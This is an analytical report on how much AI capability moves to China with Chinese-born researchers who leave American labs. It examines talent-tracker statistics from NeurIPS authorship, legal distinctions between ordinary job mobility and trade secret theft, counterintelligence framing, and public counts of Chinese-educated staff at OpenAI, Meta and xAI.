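# Chinese-born researchers in American AI labs and their return to China: how much AI capability moves with people

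## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers from China do a large part of the AI research in the United States. They work at the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and at the universities that train those companies' staff. Most stay for the long term. Some move to Chinese companies and universities, and a few who moved now run leading Chinese AI teams. China is America's main competitor in AI, so officials and the security staff of American labs want to know how much AI capability these researchers take with them.

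When a Chinese lab gains an ability that an American lab had first, how much of it came with people who changed jobs, and how much did someone steal on instruction? The answer matters because the remedies differ. Better file-server security does little to stop people from lawfully resigning and taking their knowledge with them; changes to pay, visas and working conditions might do more. Those changes would do little to stop someone from copying files, where better security might help more.

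The two shares need not add up to the whole. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study, which argues that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. Some of what looks like transfer is therefore domestic invention or careful reading of published papers. Knowledge also reaches China from researchers who stay in America. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) argues that those who write papers, hold second posts and train students with colleagues in China already pass on as much as a returnee carries home. Its main example is a specialist in the mechanics of materials, a field where researchers publish most of their findings, so the argument may apply less to AI companies that keep their methods private.

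Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that nobody can know what percentage of Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage. But he found it hard to imagine that the losses from espionage could match these researchers' contribution, which he put at a quarter to a third of US AI research. His comparison of America's gains and losses bears on whether the country should welcome these researchers, but it does not show how much of China's gain comes from hiring and how much from theft. A theft that seems small compared with all American research could still be worth a great deal to a lab that lacked what was stolen.

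### Chinese study abroad since 1978

Under Mao Zedong, China sent some thousands of students to the Soviet Union in the 1950s and afterwards sent almost nobody abroad except language students. Orleans's *Chinese Students in America* reports that the government decided in June 1978, two years after Mao's death, to send people abroad again for scientific training. That December, a first group of 52 flew to the United States. Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, told them to study hard and then come back to serve the motherland, according to Chiculture's *China's Overseas Students*. The programme's declared purpose from the start was therefore to bring knowledge home. Many American universities waived their usual English and entrance tests for the early arrivals.

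Most of those early arrivals were researchers and scholars rather than ordinary students. Of the 2,230 people China sent to all countries in 1978 and 1979, Orleans counts 420 undergraduates and 180 graduate students. The rest, many in their forties and fifties, were catching up after the isolation of the Cultural Revolution. In 1985, new rules let anyone with foreign funding and a letter of admission apply to go, so foreign universities largely replaced Chinese officials in choosing who went. Qin (2026) puts the number who have studied abroad since 1978 at more than seven million.

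The share of Chinese students who returned from abroad depends on who is counted. *Building a Sino-US cultural relations' bridge*, from the Shanghai news outlet SHINE, reports that nearly 5.2 million students went abroad between 1978 and 2017 and that more than 80 per cent returned. That figure covers all countries and levels of study. Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were much less likely to return. More than nine in ten of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. For the graduates of 2017 to 2019, the share was 83 per cent, according to *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science.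 Beijing worried about this loss from the 1980s on, and from 2006 it set up recruitment programmes to reverse it.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) notes that five or ten years earlier, China had few openings for people who wanted to work at the forefront of AI. Chinese firms have since become more competitive. One crude measure is the Arena score, which is based on votes by users who compare chatbots' answers. In May 2023 the best American model scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese one below 1,000, but by March 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford's annual AI Index. Yang Zhilin returned to China after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. By late 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and several other Chinese companies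 had recruiting booths at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference.

The question became urgent after 2018, as suspicion rose in Washington and these jobs appeared in China. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the first of a series of actual and proposed limits on Chinese student visas came that year. The Justice Department also began the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions, in 2018, and many of the period's well-publicised cases against Chinese researchers later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified themselves as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the American administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while the Chinese government offers scientists a new visa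 and large grants. A researcher who left America in these years may have done so because of pressure there, opportunities elsewhere or both, and the date of departure alone is not enough to identify the reason.

### Four groups that "Chinese" can mean

Writers on this subject use "Chinese researchers" for at least four groups of people, which overlap without matching.

A Chinese-born researcher is one born in China, regardless of where they studied or their current citizenship. A Chinese-origin researcher is one whose first degree is from a university in China. Talent studies use the second definition because personal websites and LinkedIn pages list first degrees but usually not birthplaces; Sheehan and Zhuang call it "a rough proxy" for country of origin. By this measure, 57 per cent of the elite researchers sampled in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*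 were of Chinese origin in 2025. A Chinese national is a citizen of China. Many Chinese-born researchers in America are no longer Chinese nationals, because China does not recognise dual nationality and those who become US citizens lose their Chinese citizenship. Ethnic Chinese is the broadest and loosest category, and includes people from Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, as well as Americans whose great-grandparents emigrated.

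Two hypothetical examples show how much these groups can differ. A woman born in Chengdu moves to Canada at twelve, studies in Toronto and becomes an American citizen. She is Chinese-born and ethnic Chinese, but she is neither a Chinese-origin researcher nor a Chinese national. A Malaysian man of Chinese descent takes his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then joins a lab in Seattle. He is a Chinese-origin researcher, although he was born outside China and has never been a Chinese citizen.

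These differences affect the counts. NCSES counts Chinese nationals who held temporary visas when they graduated, so it leaves out those who already had permanent residence. The study behind the SCCEI brief infers ethnicity from scientists' names and treats as a returnee any ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China. It could therefore count an American-born scientist named Chen who takes a first job in Shanghai as a returnee. Hannas and colleagues define "diaspora" scientists by both birth and nationality, yet their prominent returnees include Pu Muming and Andrew Yao, who both renounced US citizenship. In this report, a returnee is a Chinese-origin researcher who studied or worked abroad and now works in China.

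Visa rules add another mismatch because they go by nationality, while the best counts of AI talent go by the country where researchers earned their first degree. A figure for one group is weak evidence about another, and it can't show how any individual has behaved.

### Four kinds of transfer

Ordinary mobility is when a researcher changes job or country for their own reasons, without stealing material or acting on a state's instructions. Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco lab accepts a post in Hangzhou to be near her ageing parents. She returns her laptop but still has six years of experience in getting large models to train without crashing. That experience is know-how, the practical skill and judgement that a person holds in their head, much of it never written down.

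State recruitment is an offer of money, a post or research funding from a government talent programme to bring a researcher to China. For example, a provincial programme might offer a professor in Illinois a laboratory, a housing grant and a salary supplement, and he might accept, tell his university and move. Governments everywhere recruit scientists, and such an offer is not theft, though a researcher who hides it from an American funder may break other rules.

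Theft for private gain is taking protected files for one's own profit, with no foreign state or firm behind the act. For example, an engineer might decide on his own to copy his employer's training code to a personal drive in his last week and use it to attract investors for a start-up in Shenzhen. This is easy to mistake for directed theft because capability still reaches China. Directed theft is taking protected files or secrets on behalf of, or for the benefit of, a foreign state or its firms. For example, a manager at a Chinese chip company might send an employee of an American lab a list of design files and pay for each one delivered.

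American law draws a similar line in a slightly different place. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, a person who steals one "intending or knowing" that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an entity or agent of one, faces up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary trade secret theft carries up to 10. Knowledge of the benefit is enough for the heavier offence, so a conviction for economic espionage does not prove that a state ordered the theft. A Chinese company counts as a government entity only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, which can be hard to show for a privately owned AI lab. The definition of directed theft used here is wider and includes theft that a private Chinese firm commissions.

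Some cases fit more than one category. Suppose a researcher leaves an American lab for a Beijing start-up that offers him a better title and more computing power. He copies nothing. Three months after he arrives, the city awards him a talent grant he had not known about. In his second year, he recalls the exact proportions in which his old lab mixed its training data, information the lab guarded closely, and his new team uses them. The move began as ordinary mobility, and the grant came too late to have recruited him. The remembered recipe is harder to classify. The statutory definition of a trade secret covers intangible information, however stored, so remembered proportions may qualify, and he had a duty to keep them confidential. A criminal case would still have to prove intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) reads the intent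 requirements as protection for people who acquire a secret innocently. He did so in the course of his job, but whether he later used it innocently is a separate question. It makes sense to count the move as ordinary mobility and the use of the recipe as a possible trade secret violation, so that one person's career can appear under two headings.

### Counterintelligence and the framing of a move

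Counterintelligence is the work that governments and companies' security staff do to find and stop foreign spying. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) for national security law describe it as gathering information and acting to protect against espionage, sabotage and assassination by or for foreign powers. Under that description, an engineer's move to Hangzhou for her parents' sake is not a counterintelligence matter.

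Framing here means whether people first treat a researcher's move as a labour-market event or a security event. A manager who treats it as a labour-market event asks what the rival offered and whether a faster visa would have helped. A security officer who treats it as a security event checks the download logs and asks who paid for the flight. Either response may be reasonable, and a careful lab might make both. But the first treatment tends to decide which facts anyone collects. Surveys and CVs contain nothing about copied files, and investigators' case files contain very little about the many people who left without doing anything wrong. Someone who uses only one of these bodies of evidence can easily conclude that the channel it leaves out is minor.

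The argument for starting from security rests on people who are hard to tell apart from ordinary movers. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, warns of "non-traditional collectors": academics, students or business people who acquire proprietary information or sensitive technology in support of a foreign government's goals. They have no direct relationship with a foreign intelligence service, such as tasking, training or payment. They may act unwittingly, and they may be US citizens. The concern is fair, since a state can benefit from a theft it never ordered. But if collectors can be unwitting and have no sponsor, an investigator has little to look for except the information itself and where it went. Unless "sensitive" is clearly defined, the category would include many lawful career moves.

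Guidance to universities is broader still. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the national counterintelligence centre (NCSC), lists "practical knowledge and technical expertise" among the things foreign adversaries may target, alongside passwords and prototypes. Every experienced employee takes such know-how to the next job. Trade secret law is narrower, because a federal court hearing a civil trade secret claim may not use an injunction to stop a person from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and not "merely on the information the person ...".

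Framing can also change the behaviour it is meant to describe. In October 2025 a researcher named Yao Shunyu wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly labelled China a security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). He stayed in America, so no count of returnees would include him. Around the same time, a different researcher with the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. Shared names are a recurring problem in the data for anyone who tracks careers by name. A labour economist would count both moves as resignations from San Francisco companies, but a counterintelligence officer would probably investigate only the move to Tencent.

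### The steps of the estimate

Nobody has measured directly how much AI capability crosses the Pacific by either channel. An estimate has to build the answer from parts that people have measured, in roughly this order:

1. Count where top AI researchers studied and where they work now.
2. Count the Chinese-born staff inside American labs, the people with access to unpublished methods.
3. Measure how many stay and how many return.
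4. Check the result from the Chinese side, through the staff records of one lab, DeepSeek.
5. Follow the returnees who lead Chinese AI teams, since a few senior people may matter more than the totals.
6. Work out what knowledge a researcher can carry without files, and how fast it goes out of date.
7. Separate state recruitment and known thefts from private career moves.
8. Set mobility and directed theft side by side in one estimate, with the uncertainty in each.
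9. Examine what the China Initiative found and what it cost.
10. Choose among safeguards that select people by nationality, by conduct or by what they can access.

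## Counting where top AI researchers studied and where they work

Most published figures on where AI researchers come from and where they work trace back to the Global AI Talent Tracker. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee produced the first edition in 2020, according to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*. They made it for MacroPolo, the institute's in-house think tank in Chicago, which updated the tracker once before closing in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, published a third edition in September 2026.

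Each edition records where people with papers at one year's NeurIPS earned their first degree, where they went to graduate school and where they work now. Origin again means the country of the first degree, and the workplace is that of the current employer. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the career of Kaiming He. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the most cited research paper of this century. He now has a tenured post at MIT and a second post at Google DeepMind, so under the tracker's rule he is a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States.

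The sample includes graduate students, so the place where someone "works" may be the university where they are still studying. A doctoral student counts as much as the head of a research group at Google. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) estimated that cancelling the visas of all foreign students would remove more than 60 per cent of America's top AI students and nearly 20 per cent of its top AI researchers overall. Those figures imply that students made up a little under a third of the American total.

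MacroPolo describes its sample as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepted 21.6 per cent of the papers it received in 2019. But that rate is for papers, and a person who submits five is more likely to have one accepted than a person who submits one. Many able engineers submit none. In these studies, "elite" or "top" means only that someone had a paper at the conference.

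### The three editions

MacroPolo's 2019 edition used a small sample of 675 people. About 5,000 researchers had papers accepted that year, according to the blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), and MacroPolo chose a random subset of the papers and included their authors. The 2022 edition also used a small random sample. For NeurIPS 2025, Ma and Yang used AI tools to process far more records. They covered 10,280 of the 25,677 authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

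*China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, 2026) separately counted researchers at the same 2025 conference. It came out in March, six months before Carnegie's edition, and applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors. The table shows its results beside those of the three editions. Where a cell has two figures, published accounts differ.

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
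|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 675 | small random sample | 10,280 | almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% | 32% |
| China's retention rate | 34% or 37% | 57% or 58% | 69% | 68% |
| US retention rate | about 90% | not published | 89% | not published |
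| Chinese-origin share of US-based researchers | 27% | 38% | about 42% | 35% |

The retention rate is the share of people originating in a country who work there at the time of the count. China's has roughly doubled in six years and is now between Europe's 60 per cent and South Korea's 77 per cent. Google employed the most authors in 2022. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that by 2025 Peking University employed the most and Tsinghua the second most.

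Small samples make the early figures rough. About 196 people in the 2019 sample had a Chinese first degree, so chance alone could move that year's retention rate by six or seven percentage points either way. MacroPolo puts the rate at 34 per cent, counting by the researcher's location, and Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 37 per cent, counting by institution. The difference is well within that margin. The rate has since doubled, a change far too large for chance to explain.

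### What the net loss measures

Carnegie's edition reports that the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. Arithmetic on the published shares shows that these figures do not measure a single year's migration.

Of the 10,280 people in the sample, 57 per cent (about 5,860) took their first degree in China. The retention rate is 69 per cent, so the other 31 per cent, about 1,800 people, work elsewhere. The published net loss is slightly smaller because it subtracts people who studied elsewhere and now work in China. There seem to be about ninety of them, though rounding in the percentages could shift that number by fifty or more.

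The American figure works the same way. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the share of researchers working in the US at 34.2 per cent, or about 3,516 people. Subtracting the net gain of 2,145 leaves 1,371 people, or 13 per cent of the sample, which matches the published share with an American first degree. So "net gain" means the number of people who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there.

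China's net loss is a snapshot that includes researchers who may have moved decades ago, so it can't show how many leave or return each year. Someone who left Tsinghua for Stanford in 1995 and never moved again counts toward the loss in 2025, and will count again in any later edition that includes them. The total also grows with the sample. If Ma and Yang had traced all 25,677 authors and found the same shares, China's net loss would have been about 4,300.

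### A falling share and a rising number

Between 2022 and 2025, the American share of the sample fell by about twelve points, while the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in America rose by four points. The number of Chinese-origin researchers in America almost certainly rose by much more than four percent, because NeurIPS more than doubled in size. It accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, and 5,823 in 2025. The News International confused the share with the number when it wrote that the number rose by four percentage points.

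Converting the shares into numbers of people requires an estimate of how many authors the 2022 conference had. The 2025 conference had 4.4 authors per paper, and the same ratio would give about 11,800 authors in 2022. Nikkei Asia reports that 38 per cent of top researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Adding Carnegie's four percentage points gives about 42 per cent for 2025.

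| Estimated number of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 11,800 | 25,677 |
| Working in the US | 5,500 | 8,800 |
| Chinese-origin, working in the US | 2,100 | 3,700 |
| Working in China | 3,200 | 10,400 |
| Chinese-origin, working outside China | 2,300 | 4,500 |

By this estimate, the number of Chinese-origin authors in America rose by about three-quarters while America's share of the conference fell. The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. The 2019 conference had only about 3.5 authors per paper, and using that ratio for 2022 makes the rise larger. The Economist's lower shares for 2025 give about 2,900 such authors, still well above 2,100.

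The table counts people with NeurIPS papers, and part of the growth comes from the conference getting bigger and including more people who were already in the field. A doctoral student in Pittsburgh whose work was rejected in 2022 might have had a paper accepted in 2025 without moving. So the table probably overstates how fast the number of researchers grew in both countries.

The last two rows are the most relevant to how capability reaches China. The number of authors working in China grew by roughly 7,200. Even if every Chinese-origin author working abroad in 2022 had gone home, they would have accounted for about a third of that increase, and the number working abroad rose. Most of China's gain at this conference must therefore have come from people who were already studying or working in China, or who had not yet begun to publish at NeurIPS in 2022. The rise in the retention rate from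 57 to 69 per cent is consistent with this, because the rate goes up when new graduates stay in China as well as when older ones return from abroad.

### The 30:1 ratio

Carnegie's edition also reports a "balance of talent flows" of 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. This means that 30 people with a Chinese first degree work in the United States for every person with an American first degree who works in China.

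Journalists have mistaken the second number for a count of people going back to China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the US, one "made the reverse move from the United States to China". The summary published with a New York Times story describes one person in China as making "the opposite journey", which is correct if the journey starts from an American first degree but is easy to misread. A reader could conclude that only about 3 per cent of Chinese researchers in America go home, which the ratio does not show.

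Returns to China barely change this ratio. If about 42 per cent of the 3,516 US-based people in Carnegie's sample have Chinese first degrees, that is roughly 1,480 people, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies about 50 people in China with US first degrees. Suppose 100 of the 1,480 went home next year, which would be significant for Chinese AI. The ratio would fall only from about 30 to about 28, because the returnees have Chinese first degrees and so would not add to the 50.

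The second group is also odd, because anyone born in China who went to Berkeley at eighteen and then took a job in Shanghai counts as a US-origin researcher in China. Some of the fifty may be returning home, but in the ratio they look like Americans drawn to China. The fall from 46 to 30 also deserves little weight. In a sample the size of the 2019 one, which had 100 Chinese-origin people in America, a ratio of 46 to 1 would depend on two US-origin researchers in China.

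The Economist's count comes closer to measuring returns. It found that 28 per cent of Chinese-origin authors with a graduate degree from abroad were working in China in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, reporting the same analysis, adds that around three-fifths of those with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China. If the other two-fifths went abroad and 28 per cent of them came back, returnees would make up about 11 per cent of all Chinese-origin authors. Since 68 per cent of Chinese-origin authors work in China, about one in six of that group would be a returnee, or some 1,500 people across the whole conference. This estimate is rough because it includes people who did graduate study in any foreign country, including Britain and Singapore, and leaves out those who went abroad only to work.

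### Two versions of 2022

Sheehan and Zhuang report that 42 per cent of top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28 per cent in China. Carnegie's 2026 edition gives 46 and 27 per cent for the same conference. The difference is puzzling because both accounts use MacroPolo's data and both come from the Carnegie Endowment.

One possible cause is that the two accounts classify employees of foreign companies differently. MacroPolo's 2019 edition used two rules, sorting people by their employer's headquarters for one chart and by their own location for another. A scientist at Microsoft's Beijing lab would count as American under the first rule and Chinese under the second. Because American companies run large labs in London, Zurich and Beijing, the headquarters rule should produce a higher American share and a slightly lower Chinese one. The figures fit this pattern, with 46 percent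 American and 27 percent Chinese in one account and 42 and 28 percent in the other. However, the wording suggests that the rules were applied the other way round, since Sheehan and Zhuang refer to US and Chinese "institutions", while Carnegie's edition refers to people "working in" each country.

Someone may also have corrected the records between publications. There are signs that MacroPolo revised its data at least once. In its first edition, it reported that 53 per cent of researchers worked outside the country of their first degree. In its second, it gave 42 per cent for 2022 and called this a drop of 13 points, which implies 55 per cent for 2019. The Chinese-origin share for 2022 also varies. It is 47 per cent in the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest* (2024), but Carnegie's edition implies 46 per cent. Dropping people with no known employer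 would not explain the gap, since that would raise both countries' shares.

The cause remains uncertain, and the choice of starting figure affects the US trend more than the Chinese one. The US share fell by twelve points in three years if it started at 46 percent, or by eight if it started at 42 percent. China's share rose by thirteen or fourteen points, and China leads in 2025 on both versions.

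### The Economist's separate count

The Economist and Carnegie report similar retention, at 68 and 69 per cent, and rank the two countries in the same order as workplaces. But The Economist found that 51 per cent of authors had a first degree from China, while Carnegie found 57 per cent. The six-point gap is larger than one would expect from chance in a sample of almost 4,000, even allowing for co-authors who often come from the same university.

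The way each study chose people may account for some of the difference. The Economist's 600 papers averaged more than six authors each, but the whole conference had only 4.4 different people per paper, because many people had several papers. Drawing papers at random makes someone with three papers about three times as likely to appear as someone with one. This would lower the Chinese share if prolific authors are disproportionately senior professors outside China, though that is a guess. MacroPolo also drew papers at random in 2019, so The Economist's figure may be the better one to compare with the earlier editions. By that comparison, the Chinese-origin share rose by about four points after 2022, compared with eleven using Carnegie's figure.

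A chart in the same article provides a check that doesn't rely on a sample. The Economist counted lead authors by country and found 2,152 in China (37 per cent) and 1,810 in the United States (31 per cent). The chart's total is 5,763, very near the number of accepted papers, so this appears to be a nearly complete count with one lead author per paper. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, also examined every accepted paper and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. China's lead at this conference is between five and seven percentage points.

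The Economist also projects that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the past decade's trend continues. This claim is much weaker because the conference grew rapidly and publishing habits changed over that period, and those changes may not continue at the same pace.

### What a conference sample misses

Carnegie's career histories come from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the website through which they submit papers to NeurIPS. Stan reports that AI tools helped process the entries and people checked the results, but checking can't add a job that someone never listed. A researcher who moved from Seattle to Hangzhou and hasn't updated her page is still counted in Seattle. Stan also describes the 10,000 or so researchers in the sample as having full career histories. If they were included because their profiles were complete,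 they are not a random 40 per cent. Students looking for jobs have more reason than established staff to keep a profile current, and China has many students in the field.

NeurIPS is also only one conference, and counts of the whole field look very different. Digital Science, a data company, finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That ratio is more than three to one, compared with about 1.2 to 1 in the NeurIPS counts. Students account for 47 per cent of China's total, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. The United States has tended to do better when the standard is stricter. MacroPolo (2019) attributed only about 9 per cent of the most elite research at NeurIPS 2018 to Chinese-born authors, but a much larger share of the tier below. In 2022 the United States was still by far the leading workplace for the top 2 per cent. These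 comparisons predate much of China's rise.

Incentives to publish also differ. The Economist points out that scientists at Chinese institutions often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that the Chinese practice of releasing models openly may encourage publication. America's leading researchers increasingly work in labs that keep their methods secret, so someone who spends two years improving the training of an unreleased model may have nothing to submit to NeurIPS.

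In Carnegie's figures, China leads by 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,640 people if the shares hold for all 25,677 authors. The two countries would be level if America had 1,640 more researchers than China who are of similar ability but publish nothing at the conference. That is possible, since the credits for OpenAI's GPT-5 alone list 483 people, though some work in marketing and design. The people missing from the sample also tend to be those who know the unpublished methods, so the tracker is a poor guide to who has access to American labs' secrets, even though it is a good guide to the size of the pool they hire from.

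## Counting Chinese-born staff inside American labs

American AI labs do not publish where their researchers were born or educated, so outsiders have to rely on product credits, company memos, a leaked spreadsheet and press biographies, each covering a different group of people. Depending on the source, the Chinese share of a lab's team ranges from 15 per cent to two-thirds.

### Lab by lab

The most useful public list is OpenAI's credits for GPT-5, which name 483 people. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article. If the percentage refers to the whole list, that is about 72 people.

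Sánchez Baquedano (2025), however, reports in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* that the ten universities supplying the most staff to develop OpenAI's models are all American. Both findings can be true, because someone who went from Tsinghua to a Stanford doctorate counts toward Stanford's total, and 72 people spread across many Chinese universities might not put any one of them in the top ten.

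The Meta figures come from less official sources. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by The New York Times. A column in the Indian newspaper Mint, carried by Magzter, counted recruits by where they studied rather than where they were born. It included Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had just hired from Apple, and found that eight of 12 recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China.

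A social media user, crediting an anonymous employee, then posted a list of 44 people who allegedly worked in the group. NDTV reports that half were from China. According to the leaker's summary, reproduced in Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, 75 per cent had doctorates, and 40 per cent came from OpenAI, 20 per cent from DeepMind and 15 per cent from Scale, a data company. The percentages are rough, since 15 per cent of 44 is 6.6 people.

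Five of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were of Chinese descent, according to TMTPost's *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race*. The article mentions a Chinese university for only two of them, Guodong Zhang (Zhejiang University) and Zihang Dai (Tsinghua). All 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

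There seems to be no public count of Chinese-born staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员称Anthropic“不喜欢招中国人”* (2026) reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on a podcast that OpenAI has more Chinese staff because Anthropic "doesn't like hiring" Chinese people. He gave no figures, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

Visa records don't show how many Chinese-born people work in American AI labs. The government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled staff, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Meta received about 6,300 approvals in 2025 alone. These totals cover every nationality and many kinds of job, and they leave out Chinese-born staff who are permanent residents or citizens.

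| Group | People | Chinese share | Meaning of "Chinese" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 contributors | 483 | 15% | Any degree from a Chinese university | Official credits |
| xAI, founders | 12 | 17% | Chinese university named in the article | Press biographies |
| xAI, founders | 12 | 42% | Chinese descent | Press biographies |
| Meta, superintelligence group | 44 | 50% | "From China", with no definition | Anonymous leak |
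| Meta, first named recruits | 11 | 64% | Born in China | Company memo |
| Meta, the same recruits and Pang | 12 | 67% | Graduated from a mainland Chinese university | Newspaper column |

### Why the shares run from 15 per cent to two-thirds

The definition of "Chinese" makes a large difference at xAI. Greg Yang, a mathematician from Hunan province who studied at Harvard, counts as Chinese by descent but not by where he got his degree. The definition hardly matters at Meta, where the Mint column's count without Pang is seven of 11, the same as the count by birthplace. So the gap between OpenAI's 15 per cent and Meta's half or more must come mostly from something other than the definition.

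One likely cause of the difference is who was counted. Meta's group was a small team of expensive recruits, many of them taken from rivals, so its make-up is weak evidence about the rest of Meta's AI staff. The GPT-5 credits cover a much wider range of jobs. If 100 of the 483 contributors did no technical work and none of those 100 had a Chinese degree, the share with a Chinese degree among the rest would be 19 per cent.

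That is still well below the 35 per cent of US-based NeurIPS authors who, by The Economist's count, took their first degree in China. The GPT-5 team would match that share only if about 205 of its 483 members were researchers, which seems too few. Conference samples include many doctoral students, and OpenAI may hire fewer people from China than American universities do. Applying the conference share to OpenAI's staff would probably overestimate how many Chinese-origin researchers work there.

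The evidence for OpenAI is also easier to verify than the evidence for Meta. OpenAI published its credits, so anyone can repeat The Economist's count. Anyone checking the Meta count would first have to establish that the leaked list is genuine and complete. But the memo and the column support the list's general picture, because both show a Chinese majority among the group's first recruits. Reasonable estimates are 15 to 20 per cent for the technical staff behind GPT-5 and about half for Meta's original superintelligence team. Neither figure is a sound estimate for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

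### Building a count from a contributor list

An analyst who wants a better figure can start with a model's published credits, but has to decide whom to count. A list of everyone who helped with a launch will include lawyers and designers, while a list of research leads will leave out engineers who could read the training code. For a study of what knowledge researchers might take to China, access to unpublished methods matters more than job title, though credits rarely show who had that access.

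The analyst then looks for each person's education on personal websites, LinkedIn pages and doctoral theses, and records every degree separately in order to apply more than one definition. Someone with a bachelor's degree from Michigan and a master's from Peking University counts as having a Chinese degree by The Economist's test, but not as a Chinese-origin researcher. AI tools can do much of this searching, as they did for the Carnegie Endowment, but a person should check the matches.

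Missing records can affect the result more than the choice of definition. Suppose the analyst finds the education of 360 of the 483 people, and 72 of those 360, or 20 per cent, have Chinese degrees. If none of the other 123 has a Chinese degree, the true share is 15 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 40 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but a careful analyst would publish the number of people whose education is unknown beside the result.

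Names are an unreliable way to fill such gaps. A surname such as Chen or Lin does not distinguish Chinese-born researchers from other ethnic Chinese, and Greg Yang's name does not show that he came from Hunan. One of xAI's founders appears as Wu Yuhuai in TMTPost's account and as Tony Wu in The Next Web's, so an analyst relying on names could count him twice.

The opposite mistake is to merge two people. The names of two researchers, 姚顺雨 and 姚顺宇, are both spelled Yao Shunyu in English. Merging their records would make them look like one person who had seen the methods of both OpenAI and Anthropic and then moved to Tencent.

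Guessing from faces is even less reliable, because a person's appearance doesn't show where they were born or studied. When OpenAI introduced its Images 2.0 model on a livestream in April 2026, social media users said that at least half of the young Asian researchers around chief executive Sam Altman were ethnically Chinese.

### From student visa to permanent residence

A researcher's immigration status affects how easily they can change jobs or visit China. Chinese-born researchers usually earn a first degree in China, then come to an American university for a doctorate on a student visa. A visa is for entering the country, and it can expire while its holder still has permission to stay. Someone with an expired visa can live lawfully in the United States for years, but after a trip to China they would normally need a new visa from an American consulate to return. Many Chinese researchers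 told The New York Times that they were wary of leaving the United States because they might have trouble getting back in.

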